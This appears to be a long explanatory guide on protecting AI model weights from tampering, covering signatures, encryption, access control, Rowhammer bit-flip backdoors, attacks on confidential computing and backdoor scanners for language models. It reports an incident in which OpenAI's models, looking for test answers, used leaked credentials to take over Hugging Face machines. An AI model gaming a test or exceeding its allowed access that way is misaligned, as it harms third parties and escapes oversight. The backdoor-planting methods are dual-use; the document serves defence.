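Even when a release is unsigned, as many are, the firm can pin the repository revision and file hashes it has reviewed. Pinning would have protected anyone who had downloaded the earlier files from the altered templates of late November, but not from the program already hidden in those files. It also closes the gap between the two downloads in Diffusers. Zaban and Shani describe a related flaw in Transformers, where the library fetches a newer version of a repository's code after the user has approved it. The library prints a warning but runs the newer code anyway, unless the user has pinned a revision.

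### Rebuilding a GGUF file without unused bytes

A program can find data stored after the last tensor by comparing the file's length with the length its header implies. If the weights section starts 6 million bytes into a file and the last tensor ends 4,000 million bytes after that, the file should be 4,006 million bytes long. Any bytes beyond that point are not needed to run the model.

Düzgün released a tool, gguf-radar, that makes this check without running anything in the file. It can also write a copy that leaves out the unused bytes and keeps the weights unchanged. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and advised users to read its code and run it in isolation.

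Because rebuilding changes the hash, the firm should verify the publisher's signature first and sign the clean copy with its own key.

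## Encryption and access control for stored models

After the firm has checked, fine-tuned and signed its downloaded model, the file may sit in cloud storage for months. The signature lets the server detect any change when it next loads the model. Encryption keeps the stored file secret, and access control limits who can change it.

### How encryption at rest works

Encryption at rest means keeping a file encrypted in storage. Cloud systems usually do this with two keys:

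1. The firm's training system generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt the 16 gigabytes of weights.
2. It sends the data key to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never releases it. The HSM encrypts the data key with the master key and sends it back.
3. The training system stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, then erases its unencrypted copy of the key.
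4. When a server needs the model, it fetches both and asks the HSM to decrypt the data key. The HSM does so only if the server's account has permission.
5. The server decrypts the weights in its memory, where they stay readable unless something like a trusted execution environment protects them.

The data key is typically 32 bytes, so the HSM never has to process the whole model. To change the master key, the firm re-encrypts each model's data key instead of the 16-gigabyte model.

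NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with six other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends encrypting model weights at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). It also advises organisations to archive an encrypted copy of each release and store the keys elsewhere, so that a single break-in doesn't expose both. According to NSA's press release (2024), the guidance is for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who deploy AI that somebody else developed. The firm isn't in either group, but it also runs a model it didn't develop.

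Encrypting stored models prevents a thief who takes a disk from the data centre from reading them. It also protects them from an outsider who finds the firm's storage open to the internet, like the registries that Trend Micro found, as long as using the key requires a separate permission. Some storage services decrypt files automatically for anyone who may read them, so if a configuration mistake lets everyone read the files, the encryption protects only the physical disks.

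Encryption doesn't stop anyone who acts through an authorised account. An intruder with the server's credential can request the data key as the server does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns about "break glass" accounts, which give some staff access to every key for emergencies or legal compliance. These accounts bypass many other defences, and some of their holders work in departments with little technical expertise.

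### Why a secret file can still be altered

Encryption can hide a file's contents without protecting them from changes. In a stream mode, such as AES's counter mode, the software uses the key to generate a long string of random-looking bits. It then combines that string with the file, one bit at a time:

c = p ⊕ k.

Here p is a bit of the original file, k is the matching bit of the string and c is the bit that goes into storage. The operation ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. To decrypt, the server computes c ⊕ k, which gives p. An attacker can flip c without the key, and the server then gets the opposite of p.

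Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. When the fraction is zero, a positive weight equals 2^(e − 127), where e is the exponent read as a whole number. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 has this effect:

| | Sign | Exponent | e | Fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 01111110 | 126 | 0000000 | 2^−1 = 0.5 |
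| After | 0 | 11111110 | 254 | 0000000 | 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38 |

An attacker can work out where this bit is because the layout of an open-weight model is public. Even doubling the new weight gives a number too large for bfloat16, so the model would probably produce nonsense and the firm would soon notice.

An attacker who knows the original weights could make a less obvious change by flipping only the bits that differ in a backdoored version. If the firm encrypts an unmodified copy of a public model, the attacker knows every weight. Fine-tuning makes the attack harder, except in layers that it leaves unchanged.

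Disk encryption commonly uses another mode, XTS, in which changing one stored bit scrambles a 16-byte block, or eight bfloat16 weights. That gives the attacker less control, but XTS doesn't detect the change either.

Authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, detects changes to an encrypted model file. The software uses the key to compute a short tag from the encrypted data and stores the tag with the file. Before using the model, the server computes the tag again and rejects the file if the two differ. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of producing the right tag for an altered file. Software often encrypts large files in pieces, and it must then authenticate their order too, or an attacker could swap two of them.

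The authentication tag doesn't protect against someone who has the data key. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so an account that can read the model can also encrypt a different model and give it a valid tag. A digital signature avoids this because the server checks it with a public key, which can't create signatures.

Official guidance often blurs this distinction. The NSA suggests encrypting safetensors files to protect both "their integrity and confidentiality", and RAND's lifecycle guide also describes encryption as protecting both, but only authenticated encryption does. A longer RAND table of 19 weight controls includes verifying weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures, which the list of six described earlier omits.

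### Permission to read and permission to write

Stealing a model requires permission to read it, while tampering with the stored copy requires permission to write. Many accounts need only one of these. Under the principle of least privilege, the firm gives each account only the permissions that its work requires:

| Account | Read the model | Add a version | Change or delete old versions | Sign a release |
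|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Release system | Yes | Signature file only | No | Yes, after approval |
| Server | Yes | No | No | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | Only with a second person | No |

An outsider who steals the server's credential can copy the model, which might expose customers' records, but can't replace it. A dishonest engineer who runs the fine-tuning jobs can add a poisoned version but can't change the one that customers are using.

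Some permissions allow tampering indirectly. Anyone who can edit the access rules can give themselves write access, and anyone who can edit the server's settings can make it load a different file. An account that can delete the master key can make every stored model unreadable without touching the files. The firm has to restrict these permissions as tightly as write access to the weights.

The NSA recommends granting permissions by role or, preferably, by attributes, such as the device someone is using or the project they are working on. A rule based on the device could reject the server's credential when it is used from an unknown machine. The NSA also recommends that administrators log in with a phishing-resistant second factor and work from computers reserved for administration. These measures make credentials harder to steal or misuse but do little against an engineer who logs in normally.

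### Two-person approval

The NSA advises organisations to put model weights under two-person control, so that nobody can act on them alone. An older Anthropic post describes an arrangement in which no employee has permanent access to critical systems. Employees who need access have to give a coworker a business reason, and the access expires after a set time.

The firm could enforce this through its approval software or by splitting a key. To split a key K, it would generate a random string A of the same length, give A to one person and give K ⊕ A to another. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but XORing the two recovers it.

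If the firm requires two people to approve each model release, an engineer trying to release a tampered model needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. An outsider who has stolen one person's credential needs a second person's too. The requirement has to cover automated accounts as well, because an intruder who controls a deployment program could otherwise use it to publish models without anyone's approval.

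The person who approves a model's release can check that the file's hash matches the output of a recorded training run, and that the run used approved data. These checks would expose a swapped file, but not poisoned data that the firm had already approved. Reading through 16 gigabytes of weights wouldn't reveal a backdoor either.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for AI companies facing the most capable attackers, requires two people for operations on protected weights and on the keys that secure them. It includes advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to plan an attack together. NIST also warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency. A firm might therefore let one person shut a model down but require two to put a new one into service.

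### Write-once storage, version history and logs

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period. Version history keeps the old model when someone uploads a new one. The NSA recommends keeping unchangeable backups and being able to return quickly to the last known good version.

If the engineer uploads a poisoned version 3, version 2 remains intact and the firm can restore it. An outsider with the training system's credential can't destroy the clean copy either. But neither control stops the server from loading version 3, so the firm should configure the server to accept only an approved version. If the firm keeps old versions for only 30 days and discovers the tampering after 90, it may have no clean copy left.

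Write-once storage also preserves files that the firm would rather delete, such as version 1, which revealed customers' details. The firm can solve this by giving each version its own data key and storing the encrypted keys outside the write-once store. Destroying every copy of version 1's key makes the stored file permanently unreadable, so an intruder can't put it back into service.

Logs record who read, wrote or decrypted a model. A server normally decrypts its model only when it starts, so a request at another time from an unfamiliar address would suggest a stolen credential. A malicious engineer's uploads look like ordinary work, so in that case the log is more useful after the firm has found a bad model and wants to know who made it. An intruder who can edit the log can remove this evidence. The NSA advises organisations to make log data in particular unchangeable.

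### Keeping the signing key separate

The firm can limit the damage from a stolen write permission by keeping its signing key away from the accounts that write models. If the engineer or the outsider replaces a file in storage, the server rejects the new file because it has no valid signature. This works even if they also have the data key.

The separation gives little protection if the release system automatically signs whatever the training system produces, because an intruder could submit a backdoored model and receive a valid signature for it. Requiring a second person's approval before the HSM uses the signing key prevents this, provided that person checks where the file came from.

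### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows what an attacker can do with other people's credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI's models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test when they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that those accounts could write to the platform.

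Between 11 and 13 July, the models used malicious datasets to run code on 41 of the production workers that process such files, and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. Disk encryption would not have stopped someone with that much access from requesting decrypted data.

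According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test's challenges and solutions. The intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. The only customer records the intruders read were technical data about search queries.

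According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the intruders read an internal database but never wrote to it. They gained write access to Hugging Face's own source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes. Its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the intruders may have been able to publish an unauthorised package even though none was found. The models were looking for test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's weights. An intruder with a different aim could probably have used the 14 accounts to replace those users' models. A firm that had recorded the hashes of its downloads before July could check for such a replacement without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

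Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but they relied partly on logs that the intruders had left on an outside machine, and other victims can't count on finding such logs.

### RAND's security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL), based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

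| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access control, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, logs of all sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices, approval by several people, fewer people with access |
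| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protected logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stronger versions of these measures |

The firm would need SL3 to protect against the dishonest engineer, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels.

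RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft and left integrity outside the report's scope. It also excluded models that are already public, reasoning that guarding individual copies of them has no value. That reasoning works for theft, but an attacker who alters a firm's copy of a public model can still harm the firm's customers.

Some of RAND's measures against theft, such as approval by several people and central storage, also make tampering harder. Limits on outgoing data mainly prevent theft, because model weights are large. At 1 megabit per second, the firm's 16-gigabyte model would take about a day and a half to transfer out, and a 1-terabyte model about three months. A tamperer can do damage with very little data, as Liu and Tsai's single-token edit showed.

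RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to developers' technical know-how, but again deals with disclosure, not alteration.

### Developers' plans for protecting weights from alteration

Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's highest security level but add integrity and availability to its aims. They want to protect models, and the data going into them, against sabotage as well as theft. Their draft describes enclaves, which are isolated networks for systems that can access the weights directly. Staff can't write and run code interactively there, and every program must pass testing and be signed before it runs. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements, this doesn't imply endorsement.

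The draft sets out what AI companies would need for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and some of it may not be achievable. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. They also say current methods for detecting poisoned data are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a device that would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Other machines could send it inputs and receive answers but would never get the weights, so servers would not need permission to read the model. The device would still need a safe way to accept updates, since anyone able to install new weights could install bad ones.

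Anthropic's commitments have broadened from theft to tampering. Its 2025 report on its security measures describes two-person authorisation, change controls and limits on outgoing data as ways to protect weights against non-state attackers. In June 2026, the company proposed a policy framework that would treat both theft and malicious modification of a covered model's weights as critical safety incidents (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's published response to the Hugging Face intrusion focuses on containing its models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

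The October 2026 version of Anthropic's safety roadmap lists "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models as threats to prevent. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It has built a prototype that checks whether answers from its production systems came from a specific set of weights. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless error.

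The prototype could detect whether someone had swapped a model after the storage checks, which an ordinary signature on the stored file can't do. It couldn't detect a backdoor in the approved weights, because the answers would still come from the weights Anthropic expected.

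## Protecting a model while it is running

When the firm's server starts, it verifies the signed model file and loads the weights into memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU). The model runs from that copy, possibly for weeks, and checking the file can't detect later changes to the copy. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, list several ways to make such changes, including software bugs that let an attacker overwrite memory and malicious devices that write to it directly. Restarting the server reloads the verified file, which normally removes the changes but also removes the evidence of them.

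### Changing memory by reading nearby rows

Rowhammer is an attack that lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. Most computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. The memory normally prevents errors by refreshing the charge in every row many times a second. If a program accesses a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or vice versa. On one NVIDIA GPU, this took at least 12,300 accesses within about 22 milliseconds.

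Researchers discovered the Rowhammer effect in ordinary computer memory over a decade ago. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to use it to plant a backdoor on real hardware. Earlier studies had mostly simulated the bit flips in software.

### GPUHammer: ruining a model's accuracy

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits they could flip in four of its memory banks (sections of a memory chip).

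They used four of these bits to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, trying up to 50 positions in each model. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, which makes the weight enormous. One of these cut average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%, about what random guessing among 1,000 categories would achieve. The other two flips hit the fraction part of a weight and made almost no difference. The attack didn't work on models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit.

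The attacker needs permission to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, for example when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one card. The victim's weights must also share a memory bank with the attacker's data, and the card's error correction must be off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

A firm would soon notice that its model had stopped working, so this attack is better suited to sabotage than to hidden control.

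### OneFlip: planting a backdoor with one bit

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, which makes a much smaller change. It targets a weight in the last layer of an image classifier, where each weight connects an internal feature to a category. The attacker picks a weight that flipping one bit will raise moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then computes a faint image pattern that strongly activates the feature connected to that weight, and uses this pattern as the trigger.

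The feature adds its activation times the weight to the category's score. In the paper's example, the trigger raises the activation from 0.1 to 10:

| | Weight of 0.75 (before the flip) | Weight of 1.5 (after the flip) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| Image with trigger | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |

The flip hardly changes the score of an ordinary image. When the trigger is present, this feature adds 15 points to the attacker's category, which is usually enough for the model to choose it. The trigger alone is much less effective because it also raises the scores of other categories connected to the feature.

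Li and colleagues tested four models with 32-bit weights:

| Images | Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

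The models ran from DDR3 and DDR4 main memory, not GPU memory. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine, know the model's weights, have some sample images and be able to send the model images containing the trigger. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their weights secret and getting onto the right machine may be difficult. The first reason doesn't apply to an unmodified open-weight model, whose weights are public.

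Further training changes the weights but didn't reliably stop the attack. After five more rounds, the average success rate across all pairs of weight and trigger fell to about 13% or less, but the most effective pair for each model still succeeded at least 98.9% of the time.

The memory itself also limits the attacker. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that the bits an attacker can flip differ greatly between chips, so a backdoor designed for one machine may fail on another. Li and colleagues found 22,918 such bits on their two test machines, which gave them many to choose from.

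Quantisation is not a defence either. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit backdoor for quantised models. These studies don't show that one flip could plant a useful backdoor in the firm's language model, which produces long answers instead of choosing a category. However, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called PrisonBreak, which uses at most 25 flips to jailbreak language models, making them ignore their safety training.

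### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it detect and repair flips. On the A6000, tests suggest that each 16 bytes of data get one extra byte:

| Flipped bits in a 16-byte group | Result |
|---|---|
| One | The memory corrects it |
| Two | The memory detects the error but can't correct it, and the GPU stops |
| Three | The memory can mistake them for a single flip and change a fourth bit |

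In the GPUHammer tests, error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory. It would have corrected all eight bit flips, since each was in a different row. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs.

GPUThor, a stronger attack from the same laboratory, showed in 2026 that this isn't enough. With error correction off, it caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, attacking four banks produced 94 errors that the card couldn't correct and one that it didn't detect. An attacker could crash the card about once an hour.

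Planting a lasting backdoor this way would still be hard, because three flips would have to fall in the right 16 bytes. But Lin and colleagues gained administrator rights on the host without having to attack the weights, by changing the tables that control which memory a program may use. One version of the attack used the unrecognised error. Another used errors that the card had detected, and worked because programs could keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them. This second version worked only when the host's protection against device access to memory was off.

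An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Stronger error correction would help, and so would memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. GPUThor caused no bit flips in the researchers' tests on newer GDDR6 cards or cards with HBM, the type of memory in many data-centre GPUs.

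### Keeping other programs away from the model

The firm can avoid sharing hardware with people it doesn't trust. If it rents a whole GPU, no other customer can put data beside its weights. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature lets several customers share a card but gives each one separate memory channels. Lin and colleagues say this blocks GPUHammer's attack on another customer's data. OneFlip attacks main memory, so preventing it this way requires separating customers across the whole server.

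A dedicated machine doesn't protect the firm from software the firm itself runs on it. GPUThor's attack on a card with error correction needed only a program with no special privileges. A malicious pickle file loaded on the model server would put the attacker's code on the same machine as the model, which is another reason to open untrusted files on a different one. The firm should also keep other programs off the server.

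### Checking the weights in memory

The firm could also periodically hash the weights in GPU memory and compare each hash with the approved value. The check catches any change still present when it runs, whether Rowhammer, a software bug or an administrator caused it.

At minimum, the GPU has to read every weight. For the firm's 16 gigabytes and a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second, this takes

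16 × 10⁹ bytes / (2 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 0.008 seconds,

or 8 milliseconds, before any hashing. On an A6000, which reads 768 gigabytes per second, it would take about 21 milliseconds.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose hashing the weights on the GPU with a Merkle tree, as Gan and Ghodsi do in Sentry. Checking the weights on the main processor and then sending them to the GPU would give an attacker a chance to alter them on the way. The tree also makes it possible to recheck one layer without hashing the rest.

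Spoczynski and Melara aim for less than a millisecond per gigabyte but publish no timings. Gan and Ghodsi timed Sentry on an A6000 GPU. An ordinary processor needed 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model. Dividing that by Sentry's top speed-up of 269 gives about 0.1 seconds, or 11 milliseconds per gigabyte, assuming that both figures refer to the same hash function, which seems likely. At that rate, the firm's model would take about 0.2 seconds. If the GPU hashes the weights where they are, the 8.6-gigabyte model needs only 54 megabytes of extra memory. Copying the weights into one continuous block first would double the memory needed.

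### The gap between checks

An example in Spoczynski and Melara's paper repeats the check every 30 seconds. At 0.2 seconds per check, this would use less than 1% of the GPU's time. But if an attacker flips a bit just after a check, the altered model can answer customers for almost 30 seconds. At 10,000 conversations a day, three or four would begin in that time, and an attacker who knows the trigger may need only one. Checking every second would shorten that window to a second but use about 20% of the GPU's time.

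Li and colleagues make the same objection to periodic checks. A Rowhammer attacker probably could not undo a bit flip before the next check exposed it, because GPUHammer found that each vulnerable bit flipped in only one direction. Someone with administrator rights, however, could restore the original weights before each check. Checking at random times would make this harder, but an administrator could also replace the checking program with one that always reports the right hash.

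The check should cover the program as well as the weights. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) degraded a model's answers by flipping a bit in the code that runs it, without changing the weights. If a check fails, the firm should take the server out of service, reload the verified model and treat every answer since the last successful check as suspect.

### Confidential computing step by step

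Confidential computing runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, out of the administrator's reach. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, isolate a whole virtual machine and encrypt its main memory. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to a GPU. The firm could use it as follows:

1. The firm encrypts its model and gives the decryption key to a key service, along with the hashes of the software allowed to use it.
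2. The server's processor starts a protected virtual machine and measures it, meaning that it hashes the code it loads.
3. The key service sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the measurements, using a key tied to the chip. This report is the attestation, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old one. The GPU supplies a similar report.
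4. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, that the measurements match the approved hashes and that the processor's internal software is up to date.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, checks their signature and hash, and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

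If an intruder steals the server's credential and changes the server's software to copy the weights, the credential would be enough to obtain the key under ordinary encryption at rest. Here, the key service also checks a measurement of the software. The altered software produces a different measurement, so the service does not release the key.

The measurement in step 2 normally covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded later. For the attestation to show which model is running, the measured software has to check the model's hash and reject any other model. Even then, the attestation, like a signature, does not show whether the model contains a backdoor.

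### Physical attacks on protected memory

In late 2025, researchers published cheap attacks on this hardware. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

TEE.fail records the traffic to DDR5 memory, the type in newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000. According to SC Media, the attack exploits Intel's and AMD's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. The researchers extracted keys from both companies' systems, in some cases including the key that signs attestations.

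An attacker with that key can forge the report in step 3, and the key service would then release the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The researchers also showed that stolen keys could defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection. A key service that accepts only specific, registered processors would reject a forgery made with a key from the attacker's own server, but not one made with a key from the firm's server.

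Battering RAM can change memory as well as read it. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, says the device costs less than 50 euros. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an earlier encrypted version. It works on servers with DDR4 memory that use AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs.

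Both attacks require physical access to the server, and the manufacturers treat them as outside the protection their products promise. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, and SC Media reports that Intel plans none either. In its response to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) stresses that the researchers assume direct access to the hardware.

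Confidential computing remains useful for a firm worried about other customers or remote intruders. It offers less protection against a dishonest data-centre technician, so the firm still has to trust the cloud company to control who can open its servers.

Software updates may not solve the problem. Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for BadRAM, an attack that some of the same researchers published in 2024. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the announcement of a talk that May, explains that Battering RAM defeats those fixes because it changes the memory's behaviour after the server has started.

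## Searching a model's weights for a backdoor

Signatures and memory checks can't show whether the model already contained a backdoor when the firm downloaded it. Backdoor scanners look for one by trying to work out the attacker's trigger, or the response it produces, without knowing either in advance.

### Rebuilding triggers in image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an early general method for image classifiers, is based on the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. Suppose a backdoored model labels any picture with a small white square in the corner as a speed-limit sign. Changing a few pixels is then enough to make the model label any picture as a speed-limit sign, while making it label the picture as a stop sign would take many more.

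The method measures this for each class t. It searches for a pattern Δ, which holds replacement colours, and a mask m, which sets how far to replace each pixel. Applying them to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small ones.

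After searching every class, the method looks for a mask that is abnormally small. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. Suppose a model has seven classes, with masks of 20, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104 and 108 pixels. The median is 96 and the MAD is 8, so the 20-pixel mask has an index of 76 / 11.9 ≈ 6.4. The next highest index is about 1. The class with the 20-pixel mask is probably the attacker's target, and its mask and pattern approximate the trigger.

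The test assumes that most classes are clean, since a small mask would otherwise not stand out. It also assumes that the trigger is small and fixed. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

### Why the search doesn't work on text

The computation needed to rebuild triggers grows in proportion to the number of classes, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). That is manageable for a classifier with 10 or even 1,000 classes. But a language model has no list of classes, and the attacker's target could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹ possible targets that are seven tokens long.

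Finding the trigger would be hard even if the target were known. A program searching for an image trigger can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but words can't be adjusted in small steps. The trigger also has to work with many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried four methods of searching for the trigger and target together on a poisoned model with 7 billion parameters. None had settled on a solution after 1,000 rounds.

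Some harmless words also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive, as it should. A scanner therefore has to exclude such words before it searches.

### BAIT and ICLScan

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, looks for the attacker's target response instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed malicious response learns to predict each token of it from the ones before. Given the first token, the model can therefore produce the rest, even without the trigger.

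BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to the end of about 20 harmless prompts. If the token is "Click", a clean model continues a question about national parks differently from one about cooking, but a backdoored model might continue both with the same malicious link. BAIT scores the most consistent continuation from 0 to 1. In the tests reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it flagged a model if the score exceeded 0.9.

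BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. On 153 models, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

BAIT has done worse on other backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that in tests, BAIT failed to flag models with a backdoor triggered by the length of the input.

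*ICLScan* requires only the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. It puts a few examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor will learn a second one more easily than a clean model will learn its first. The tester has to know what kind of malicious behaviour to look for.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that searches for the trigger but first narrows down where to look. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. In their tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

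1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the likeliest one to sampling quite randomly. The resulting texts often contain poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
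3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers 2, 5 or 10 tokens long. It puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which should be low for a real trigger.
4. It takes the 10 candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The loss for a candidate x is the average, over the test prompts, of

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div.

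Attention weights determine how much each token influences the processing of later ones. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens back to the candidate's, multiplied by a constant that was 1 in these tests. In backdoored models, this average is low for the real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

L_ent measures entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. An ordinary request for a poem allows many first words, so the entropy is high. If a trigger forces one fixed sentence, the entropy falls almost to zero. Penalties stop the search from favouring candidates that merely make the model end its answer at once or repeat a single token.

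L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

L_div = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t).

The scanner first records the model's answer without the candidate, as tokens b₁ to b_S. It then adds the candidate and finds the probability p_t(b_t) that the model now gives each of those tokens. With a vocabulary of |V| = 32,000 tokens, L_div is about −0.07 for a candidate that leaves each original token with a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 for one that lowers each probability to 0.0001. The second candidate looks much more like a trigger.

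The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counted most. For backdoors that insert security holes into code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because the output varies and entropy falls less.

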